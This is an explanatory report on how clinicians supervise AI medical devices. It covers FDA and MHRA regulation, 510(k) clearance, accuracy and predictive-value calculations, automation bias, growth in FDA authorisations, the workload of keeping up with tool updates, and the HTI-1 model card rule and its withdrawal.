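# AI medical devices and the clinicians who must supervise them

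## What AI medical devices are and what supervising one involves

An AI-enabled medical device is a product that uses artificial intelligence and that regulators treat as a medical device because its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, monitor or prevent disease. Many analyse scans or heart traces, and others use patient records. Hospitals also use clinical AI that falls outside device law, such as software that writes up consultations. The usual safeguard for both groups is a "clinician in the loop", a doctor, nurse or other professional who must review each output before it affects a patient's care. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ*, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. They argue that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers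 to doctors.

In their opening example, an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the tool's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps further unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to write down why, reassure the patient and justify leaving the nodule alone. If the tool then turns out to be right, she has delayed a cancer diagnosis and may face a legal claim.

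The visit is hypothetical, but disagreement of this kind is easy to find. In *Preliminary analysis of AI-based thyroid nodule evaluation in a non-subspecialist endocrinology setting*, Fernández Velasco, Estévez Asensio and colleagues (2025) used a commercial tool, Koios DS, to analyze ultrasound images from 80 patients whom general endocrinologists had already examined. The tool classed 80% of nodules as solid, while the endocrinologists classed 36% as solid. It reported microcalcifications, bright specks that raise the suspicion of cancer, in 10.7% of nodules, while the endocrinologists reported them in 1.3%. The researchers concluded that the tool tended to overestimate risk. The endocrinologists made their assessments without the tool, though, so the study doesn't show how they would have handled the disagreement.

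These differences matter because they can change whether a doctor recommends a biopsy. The American College of Radiology's scoring system, TI-RADS, adds up points for a nodule's appearance. A nodule that is part cyst and part solid, and as bright as the gland around it, scores 2 points if it has no other suspicious features, and needs no biopsy. If the same nodule is read as solid and darker than the gland, it scores 4, which calls for a biopsy once it measures 1.5 cm. *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* likewise notes that small disagreements between AI and human readings of single features can change the score. The clinician's reading is also an imperfect reference, because accuracy in thyroid ultrasound varies a lot with the operator's experience and scanning technique, as *The human variable* (2026) notes.

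Most endocrinologists have not faced this problem yet. The American Association of Clinical Endocrinology (AACE, 2026) reported that the FDA has cleared AI tools for thyroid nodules, but that they are not widely used.

### What the endocrinologist has to do

Before she can weigh the flag, she needs to know the tool's intended use: the patients, users, setting and purpose for which the regulator authorised it. A tool built to help a radiologist grade nodules in a referral centre may behave differently in a general clinic. The intended use should also make clear how far she can rely on the output, but manufacturers are often vague about this. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, a piece by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises device makers, says clinicians often can't tell whether they should rely on the output or first reach their own view.

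Then she has to judge the output for this patient. In the thyroid case, she can check the image to see whether the nodule is solid, and consider information the tool may not have had, such as an earlier scan. She then accepts or overrides the output and records why. *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025) describes a framework from Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints. One part guides ethical decisions with AI, and another, called RECORDS, is for documenting them.

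The last task is to report errors, which is difficult because they can go unnoticed. If she skips the biopsy, no laboratory result will show which judgment was right, and she may find out only years later or never. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that British manufacturers must report serious incidents with their devices to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. But a manufacturer will rarely hear of an error that no clinician noticed.

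Supervising an AI medical device takes more than a clinician's presence. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to keep working safely when the system is down.

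### Kinds of tool, by what they output

The thyroid flag is fairly easy to check because the evidence is on the screen. Image detection tools generally work this way. They mark a suspicious spot on a scan, sometimes with a score, and the clinician looks at the spot.

Worklist triage software gives the clinician less information. It flags a scan as urgent and moves it up the radiologist's queue, usually without marking where the problem is. The flag only changes the reading order, so the radiologist must still read unflagged scans in full. The FDA has reminded clinicians by letter that software for spotting blocked brain arteries can't rule out a blockage.

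A risk score turns a patient's record into a number or an alarm, such as a warning of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. To check the score, the nurse or doctor has to reassess the patient, because there is no picture to look at again.

With autonomous diagnosis, clinicians no longer check each case. Hardian Health describes a chest X-ray tool from Oxipit, one of its clients, that reports normal films by itself and takes them off the radiologists' list, while a person audits a sample of its reports. Hardian calls this role "on the loop".

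Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in ordinary language, can produce a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. To check the answer, the clinician must know enough medicine to notice what is wrong or missing. Documentation tools also use LLMs. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician checks against what she remembers of the conversation.

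### Which of these are devices

In the United States the answer turns on what the software does. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency reads the Act's four conditions, and software must meet all of them to escape:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
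2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct or replace it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Image tools, including those for detection, triage of scans and autonomous reading, fail the first condition. The FDA's examples include software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule.

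Whether the FDA actively oversees a risk score depends mostly on urgency. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device under active oversight, as is a sepsis alarm. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis of the advice. Its examples sort software by function, not by who wrote it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe emergency department risk scores as often locally developed and unregulated, but a hospital's home-made sepsis alarm can still fit the description of a device even if the hospital never sought permission for it.

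LLM advice to clinicians falls under the same four conditions. Software that gives a single recommendation fails the third, but in January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy and said it won't enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. The agency gives examples but no general test for when only one option is appropriate. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by another law firm, Covington, judged that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. These conditions don't exempt software that advises patients directly.

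The fourth condition makes supervision part of the law. One FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which its developers trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. Although the follow-up is not urgent and the user has time to think, the FDA still counts the program as a device because the clinician can't see which inputs it considered, how the training cases were distributed or which variables drove the advice. Software can therefore be exempt from device regulation partly because a clinician is able to check it, but the exemption does not depend on whether busy clinicians actually do.

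Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), puts more weight on what the manufacturer claims. Its guidance of 29 July, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), gives nine examples. A scribe is not a device if a clinician reviews its output and it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a letter, or suggests billing-style clinical codes from words the speakers used. A scribe that offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses is a device, even if the interface carries a disclaimer. The manufacturer's claims can also make a product a device without any change in its functions. The MHRA describes two identical summarising scribes, and only the one whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is a device.

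The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a summary is more than a record, because the software selects what is important enough to include and a doctor may later act without the information it left out. Earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to hold a basic device registration before they could join the approved list for scribes. The same product can now fall outside device regulation, though the clinician's duty to check the note has not changed. The College's concern about omissions is reasonable, since they are harder to spot in a fluent summary than a wrong word is in a transcript. However, suppliers declared the basic registration themselves, so its loss removes less outside scrutiny than the word "unregulated" suggests.

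### What 510(k) clearance means

Even for a product that is a device, authorisation may involve less testing than clinicians assume. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer notifies the FDA before sale and argues that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate. Manufacturers can often show equivalence using stored images, without a trial on patients. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate goes through the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval based on their own evidence. The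 endocrinologist can therefore conclude from clearance that her tool compares acceptably with an earlier product for a stated use, but not whether patients in a clinic like hers do better with it.

### Reading the accuracy figures

What she will usually find in the product literature is a handful of accuracy measures. They all come from comparing the tool's results with the truth, for example a biopsy:

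- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of cancers the tool catches.
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives), the share of benign nodules it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of its flags that are really cancer.

Most tools compute a score and flag a case when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more benign nodules, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on what the tool is for.

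Healio's *Artificial intelligence may be used to identify benign thyroid nodules* (2022) reported that one thyroid classifier had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 61% and a positive predictive value of 40%. These figures imply roughly 210 cancers in every 1,000 nodules. The classifier would flag 204 of those cancers and miss 6. It would also flag 308 of the 790 benign nodules, so only about 40% of its 512 flags would be correct.

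Now move the tool to a clinic where only 50 nodules in 1,000 are cancers, and suppose that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It flags about 49 cancers and 371 benign nodules, and the positive predictive value drops to about 12%. The general formula, with *p* for the proportion of nodules that are cancers, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

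An endocrinologist in the second clinic has good statistical reason to distrust a flag, but she can't override every flag, because 49 are correct. A negative result from this classifier is much stronger evidence than a positive one, which fits its purpose, because its developers offered it as a way to pick out nodules that don't need a biopsy.

### Automation bias and complacency

A person who knows the figures may still use them badly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the endocrinologist sends a patient for biopsy because of the flag, although she had correctly recognised a cyst. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a nurse might see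 that a patient is confused and breathing fast but not call a doctor, because the sepsis alarm is silent.

Automation complacency is when clinicians check a device's output less carefully because it has usually been right. A family doctor reads every line of the AI scribe's notes in the first month, finds almost nothing wrong, and by the sixth month signs them at a glance. When a note records the wrong dose, she misses it because she hasn't read it closely. If she had compared the software's version with her own memory and trusted the software, the error would be automation bias instead.

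The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the device's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### Non-specialists, and who does which part

A clinician can be a non-specialist in two senses. She may lack expertise in AI, and so not know what a threshold is or why a tool might fail on her patients. Or she may be using a tool outside her clinical field. The general endocrinologists in the Koios study, for example, knew thyroid disease but had no subspecialty training in thyroid imaging. Many clinicians are non-specialists in both senses.

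The second sense creates a problem because developers often aim tools at these users. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* recommends automated advice as a reference for clinicians without thyroid imaging training, especially in poorly resourced primary care, and says a licensed clinician must confirm every decision. It adds that most such prototypes have been tested only in referral hospitals.

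van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, defines a commission error as following wrong advice *despite* holding contradictory clinical information. A family doctor who can't read a thyroid ultrasound has no such information. If she follows a false flag, bias may have nothing to do with it, and telling her to be more vigilant won't help. The FDA's definition of a health care professional does not separate these users by expertise either. It takes in nurses, pharmacists, dentists, social workers and technologists along with physicians, although for its fourth condition the agency expects the intended user to have enough time and training to understand the basis of the advice.

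Supervision also differs by job. Physicians mostly decide whether to accept or override a diagnosis or treatment, as in the thyroid case, and they sign the notes. Nurses are more likely to respond to alarms and risk scores at the bedside, where they reassess the patient and decide whether to call for help, often while several other patients wait. Administrators may never see a device's output, but *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes healthcare organisations responsible for purchasing, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response, which individual clinicians can't do from the clinic.

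A clinician working alone may not even be able to find out whether a product is a medical device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on AI scribes that predates the MHRA's guidance on the question, found that British clinicians lacked support when they wanted to verify a product's regulatory status. The MHRA published that guidance in July 2026, and on the same day NHS England sent a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), to chief executives and chief information officers, including chief nursing and clinical information officers.

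## How many AI tools clinicians now face

The fullest public record of AI medical devices is the FDA's list of those it has authorised for sale in the United States. The agency updated it on 4 September 2026, according to its device news log, *CDRH New* (2026). In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries in the full table, copied from the FDA's website in October. The decisions date from September 1995 to 29 June 2026.

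IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a consultancy that serves drug and device makers, gives the yearly counts from the same version of the list:

| Year of decision | Authorisations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2015 | 42 | 42 |
| 2016 | 18 | 60 |
| 2017 | 27 | 87 |
| 2018 | 65 | 152 |
| 2019 | 80 | 232 |
| 2020 | 114 | 346 |
| 2021 | 129 | 475 |
| 2022 | 162 | 637 |
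| 2023 | 226 | 863 |
| 2024 | 235 | 1,098 |
| 2025 | 335 | 1,433 |
| 2026, to 29 June | 181 | 1,614 |

Alshahrani estimates that authorisations grew by about 35% a year between 2016 and 2025. Three in five entries date from 2023 or later, so doctors who finished medical school in 2022 did so before most of these products reached the US market. Alshahrani concludes that authorisations are still accelerating, but the FDA authorised only 3% more devices in the first half of 2026 (181) than in the first half of 2025 (176). Late additions to the list may raise the 2026 figure.

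### Why published totals differ

Published totals for the FDA's list of AI devices in December 2025 include 1,357, 1,430, 1,433 and 1,451. They differ partly because analysts copied the list at different times, and the FDA often adds devices months after it authorises them. The early December 2025 update covered decisions from mid-July to the end of September, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*. Before that, the FDA did not update the list from September 2024 until July 2025, according to *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025).

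Old versions of the list therefore undercount devices. The list had 691 devices in October 2023, but IntuitionLabs counts 807 in the September 2026 version with decision dates up to that day in October 2023.

This delay probably explains the small gap between 1,430 and 1,433. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 in a copy of the list they downloaded on 1 March 2026, while 1,433 comes from the September version. The figure of 1,451 is harder to explain because it is larger than the later count. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives it as the previous year's total, and the trade press reported it for the end of 2025. It may cover everything on the list in early 2026, including some January decisions that Lee and Youn removed from their count.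 For devices authorised by the end of 2025, 1,433 is the best current figure.

The count also depends on the method. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, combined the FDA's database with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology and ended the count at 5 December. The consultancy Innolitics, in its own count, found 295 AI device clearances in 2025, compared with 335 authorisations on the FDA's list.

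None of these totals is complete. On the page that hosts its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the list is "not a comprehensive resource". FDA staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and checking device classifications, so they can miss a product whose summary doesn't mention AI. The list could also become less complete. In September 2026 the FDA published a notice on exempting radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification, also called 510(k). Exempt devices have no clearance summary for staff to search.

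### Specialties and routes to market

The FDA assigns each device to a review panel named after a medical specialty. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 entries, or 76%. Cardiovascular devices come next with 154 (9.5%), then neurology with 73 (4.5%), anaesthesiology with 30, gastroenterology-urology with 27, and haematology with 22. The other 12 panels share the remaining 78 entries.

Radiology's share has fallen from a peak of 86% in 2020–2022 to 77% since the start of 2023, although the number of radiology authorisations more than doubled between those periods. Other specialties started from very low numbers. Alshahrani counted 6 neurology entries in the earlier period and 53 in the later one, many of them for surgical navigation and robotic guidance. Gastroenterology and urology together went from 4 to 22, of which 16 help find polyps during endoscopy.

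These shares understate how many non-radiologists must deal with AI, because the specialty that uses a device may differ from the one whose panel reviews it. Lee and Youn give the example of an imaging triage tool that is classified under radiology, although emergency physicians or neurologists act on its alerts.

About a quarter of the entries, 399, are for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners. AI in this equipment may reduce noise or reconstruct the image before anyone looks at it. Alshahrani suggests that clinicians may notice this AI less than standalone software. A radiologist could therefore rely on it without counting it among her tools.

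The 510(k) route accounts for 1,553 entries (96.2%), De Novo for 40 (2.5%) and premarket approval for 21 (1.3%). Of the 40 De Novo decisions, 22 created product categories in which manufacturers later obtained 181 clearances through 510(k). A hospital may therefore have to choose between several similar devices, usually without evidence on patients' outcomes. Lunde found such evidence for only 3 of 1,357 devices.

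### Why the list is a poor measure of one clinician's load

An entry on the list means that a manufacturer may sell a device, not that any hospital has bought it or any clinician uses it. Alshahrani cautions that the study measured authorisation rather than adoption, and Lee and Youn say the same of theirs. A doctor in a small clinic may never encounter more than a few of the 1,614 devices.

She may also use several tools that are not among them. The FDA regulates only some health care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so locally built risk scores and scribes that only draft notes may be missing from the list. LLM assistants are missing too, because as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or runs on an LLM, according to Mesko. The American list also doesn't show which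 products British suppliers have registered as low-risk devices on their own declaration.

A family doctor might use an AI scribe to draft her notes, ask an LLM about unusual symptoms, and work with a record system that scores patients for their risk of hospital admission. She has to supervise all three tools, but the FDA's list may include none of them, even though it includes hundreds of scanners that she will never operate.

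Surveys of whether clinicians use AI don't measure how many tools each clinician uses, because a nurse with one documentation tool and a radiologist with fifteen image-reading tools would both answer yes. A hospital inventory gives a better estimate if it covers tools in use rather than tools bought, includes AI built into scanners and record systems, and lists which staff receive each tool's output.

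### How much there is to learn

A rough calculation shows how the load builds up. Its inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements:

- A clinician uses 12 AI tools.
- She needs two hours to learn each one.
- Each tool has two material updates a year, meaning updates that change how she should interpret or use its output.
- She needs 30 minutes to understand each update.

Learning the tools takes 12 × 2 = 24 hours. Keeping up with them takes 12 × 2 × 0.5 = 12 hours a year. If all 12 tools arrive at once and a full year of updates follows, she spends 36 hours in the first year, most of a working week. In general:

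Hours in a year = (new tools × hours to learn each) + (tools in use × updates per tool × hours per update)

If the hospital replaces three of her tools each year, the continuing load rises from 12 hours to 18. These figures don't include the time she spends checking outputs.

Two hours per tool is a modest amount of time for the clinician to learn everything that supervising it requires, from its intended use to how to report a fault. Twelve hours a year for updates is manageable if her employer sets the time aside. Otherwise she has to find it between patients or after work, and she will probably skim the notices.

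### How updates make earlier knowledge obsolete

Even an improvement can mislead a clinician who learned the previous version. In the clinic where 50 of every 1,000 nodules are cancers, about 12% of the flags from the thyroid classifier described earlier are correct. If an update raised the classifier's specificity from 61% to 80% and left its sensitivity unchanged, it would still flag about 49 cancers but only 190 benign nodules instead of 371, so about 20% of its flags would be correct. An endocrinologist who missed the notice would still expect about 12% to be correct and would be too quick to override the classifier.

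When a new version of a device goes through its own authorisation, it gets its own entry on the FDA's list. Alshahrani grouped the list's 1,614 entries by manufacturer and product name and counted 1,195 distinct devices. By that estimate, about a quarter of the entries are further authorisations for products already on the list.

Other changes don't appear there. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a plan for future modifications that a manufacturer submits when it first applies for authorisation. It describes what the manufacturer intends to change, how it will make and test each change, and how it will assess the effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

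The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. IntuitionLabs reports that only 30 of the 295 devices in Innolitics' count for 2025, about 10%, had such a plan. But in June 2026 the FDA published a classification for a type of image-measuring software whose official name includes "With Predetermined Change Control Plan", so the plans may become routine for at least some products.

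A PCCP benefits patients by letting a manufacturer correct a weakness sooner. A device can also keep its name and original authorisation while its performance changes, so a clinician who looks it up on the FDA's list will find the same entry as before.

LLM tools can change in even more ways. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an FDA discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026. According to the article, such a device can change when there are changes to its underlying model, the prompts that instruct the model, the way it retrieves information, or the guardrails that restrict its answers. If a hospital's LLM assistant had a material update every month, and each took 30 minutes to understand, keeping up with that one tool would take six hours a year, half the time required for all 12 tools in the earlier calculation.

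### Why the load differs by job

The number of tools is only part of the load. It also matters how much a person's knowledge of one tool helps with the next. The table changes the earlier assumptions to suit four jobs, and its figures are again illustrative:

| Job | Tools | Initial learning | Updates each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 12, all for imaging | 2 hours for the first and 1 hour for each of the others: 13 hours | 12 hours |
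| Family doctor | 12, across six clinical fields | 2 hours each, plus 1 hour of background on each field: 30 hours | 12 hours |
| Ward nurse | 4, across three clinical fields | 2 hours each: 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Administrator | 60, across the hospital | 30 minutes to review each: 30 hours | 60 hours |

The radiologist learns faster because her tools all work on images she already knows how to read. Once she understands the threshold in a chest X-ray tool, she can apply the idea to a mammography tool. She is more likely to struggle with the number of outputs, since several tools may process the same scan.

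The family doctor's tools have less in common. Knowing why an AI reading of a heart trace fails tells her little about why a skin lesion classifier does. She may use each tool only a few times a month, so she has fewer chances to learn how it tends to fail and more time to forget what she learned. Her tools may also come from different companies, each with its own screens and instructions. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 502 of the 740 companies on the FDA's list had only one authorised device. The FDA seems aware that expertise matters here, because in its August discussion paper it raises questions about functions that generalists use in place of specialists.

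A ward needs trained nurses on every shift, so even a few hours of training per nurse add up. If 40 nurses share a ward and each spends four hours a year on updates, the total is 160 hours. The hospital also has to reach night staff, part-time staff and agency nurses before an update takes effect. Otherwise, two nurses on the same ward may respond differently to the same sepsis alarm because only one knows that its threshold has changed.

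The administrator has to keep track of everyone else's tools, though she doesn't need to interpret scans. With 60 tools and two material updates each, she receives 120 notices a year, about one every three days. For each one, she has to work out which staff the change affects and whether they need to know before their next shift.

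## What clinicians are told about a device, and why its accuracy may not hold

A clinician needs to know how well a tool performs before she can decide how far to trust it. The manufacturer knows most about this, but its knowledge reaches her through several documents, each of which can omit useful details.

When the manufacturer of the endocrinologist's thyroid tool applied for clearance, it sent its test results to the FDA, which put a summary of the application on its website. The summary's main purpose is to show that the tool is equivalent to an earlier product. The manufacturer also wrote the labelling, which for software is mostly a user manual with the intended use, instructions and warnings. The manual went to the hospital that bought the tool, where the IT department may have filed it and someone may have condensed it into a page of guidance or a training slide. On her screen, the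 endocrinologist sees an outline around a nodule and the words "highly suspicious". To find out how often that assessment is wrong, she has to work back through the documents, usually while a patient waits.

### What the public summaries contain

Several outside teams have checked the FDA's summaries in bulk. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues had six reviewers go through the public documents for 1,016 authorised devices and record how the manufacturers described the AI (*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*). The reviewers found no AI-specific detail for 158 devices (15.6%) and only basic AI terms for another 291 (28.6%). For the remaining 567 (55.8%), the manufacturers named a technique, such as machine learning or a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images.

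These figures measure how openly manufacturers describe their technology, not how well they inform clinicians. A manufacturer could get into the best group just by using the words "machine learning". The endocrinologist gains little from learning that her tool is a convolutional neural network, because she still doesn't know how often its flags are wrong or which patients the manufacturer tested it on. The paper dates its count to December 2024 in one place and May 2025 in another, and the FDA's list has since grown to 1,614 entries.

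*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers facts that a clinician could use. Its researchers examined the summaries of the 691 devices on the FDA's list up to 2023:

| Fact | Summaries that included it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Specificity | 152 (22.0%) |
| Where the testing took place | 127 (18.4%) |
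| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 (4.5%) |

Some of these gaps are harmless. Software that sharpens a scan doesn't give positive or negative results, so it has no sensitivity to report. But every test on patients or their scans has a location, and fewer than one summary in five reported it. The manufacturer may have measured a missing figure and shown it to the FDA, but the clinician hasn't seen it.

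### How much testing lies behind a clearance

The earlier finding that 3 of 1,357 devices had evidence on patients' outcomes comes from a review that Lunde and colleagues published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. Their software searched the FDA's summary pages for identifiers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, and then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for publications from those trials. Human reviewers read the register entries.

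The researchers found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results on the register and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a main endpoint that directly reflected a benefit to patients, such as survival, avoiding serious illness or being able to live normally. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning they collect new data after the study begins, but the paper's breakdown lists four of them as retrospective.

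The method undercounts testing because it picks up a trial only if its register number appears in the FDA's summary, so it can miss trials that began after clearance. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. An older analysis by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, which counted both registered and unregistered validation studies, gives much higher numbers. According to MedTech Dive, it found 148 prospectively tested devices, 22 of them in randomised trials, even though the FDA's list was shorter then.

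Other counts also suggest that manufacturers have tested most devices in some way. Hayes (2025) reported in *Study* that 505 of 903 devices had a clinical performance study at the time of clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers reported a formal trial for 8.6% of orthopaedic devices, an analysis of existing patient data for 68.6%, and no clinical testing for 22.8%. The usual evidence is therefore a test on stored scans or records, which can show whether the software finds a fracture but not whether patients recover better when surgeons use it.

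For many devices, that may be enough. It would make little sense to ask whether a program that reduces noise in a CT scan lowers the death rate. Even a good cancer detection tool affects survival only through the biopsies and treatment that follow, and a trial might need thousands of patients and many years to show a difference. But a sepsis alarm is meant to prevent deaths and organ damage, so it is fair to ask whether it does. The low figure of 3 in 1,357 covers both kinds of device. The review also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which mostly reach the market by the same 510(k) route and may be no better tested.

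The trials leave out many of the patients whom clinicians treat. Nearly all of the 34 excluded children. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, so doctors who use those devices on pregnant patients are relying on results from patients who weren't pregnant. Nine of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and another 16 enrolled no more than 500. Only nine reported results for subgroups, such as women or older patients.

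### Model cards and the HTI-1 rule

The US government tried to give clinicians access to more information about the AI inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and nearly every American hospital has a certified one, partly because some Medicare payments depend on it. In January 2024 ONC published a rule called HTI-1. From the start of 2025, the rule required vendors of certified systems to disclose 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied. People often call this set of disclosures a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

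The attributes included the tool's purpose, training data, performance figures and any testing on outside data. Vendors also had to disclose how they checked for fairness, when they would update the tool and which uses they warned against, all in plain language. They could display this information directly, put it behind another click or link to it on another page, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A ward doctor might therefore see a patient's risk score without ever seeing the information about the tool.

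The design drew partly on a "Model Facts" label that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had made for Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis. ONC cited the label several times in the rule, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. DIHI later updated the label to fit the 31 attributes and lets anyone copy it, so a hospital can write one for a tool it built itself.

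HTI-1 did not require hospitals to do that. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the rule didn't cover predictive tools that a vendor's customers developed or added themselves. The rule also set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor with a poor model could comply by disclosing that it was poor.

ONC has withdrawn the requirement. It proposed the change in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that vendors no longer have to provide source attributes, let users see or edit them, or carry out the risk management that HTI-1 required for predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026.

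ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but in the end removed only 14. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to leave the decision-support criterion alone, but ONC still ended the model card requirement.

Vendors can still publish cards voluntarily. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals and practices to review their contracts, since customers will now have to negotiate for many capabilities that certification used to guarantee. A large hospital group can probably insist on a card, but a family practice with three doctors probably can't. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information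 Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it is unclear whether the agency would bring back any disclosure requirement.

### Whether clinicians read the cards

ONC justified the change partly by arguing that nobody used the cards. It wrote in its proposal that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. Developers of record systems had told the agency that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use them.

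This is weak evidence, because the developers had to produce the cards and wanted the requirement removed. Any record of who opened a card would be in computer logs held by the developers or their customers, so public evidence would be lacking whether or not clinicians read the cards. Still, probably few do, since a doctor with ten minutes for each patient is unlikely to have time to read 31 attributes.

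ONC also pointed out that the benefits it expected had not appeared. When it wrote HTI-1, it estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025, it had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI. But the cards had been available for less than a year by then, a short time for a hospital to compare sepsis models, buy a better one and measure the difference.

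Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, argues that the agency considered the wrong readers. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), written before the final rule, he says the cards were mainly for the people who buy, audit and approve tools. Without a standard card, each hospital has to question each vendor itself. This defence is more convincing than one that depends on clinicians reading the cards at the bedside, because a committee can spend an hour on a card so that hundreds of clinicians don't have to. But ONC's statement also covered administrators, and Craige gives no example of a committee that rejected a tool because of its card.

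### The same tool in general practice

Even a clinician who reads an accurate card can misjudge a tool if her patients differ from those in the test. As with the thyroid classifier described earlier, a flag means less where the disease is rarer. Suppose the card gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, which the manufacturer measured in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients had the disease. It then sells the tool to general practices, where 1% of patients have it. For every 1,000 patients:

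| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 90 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 1 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
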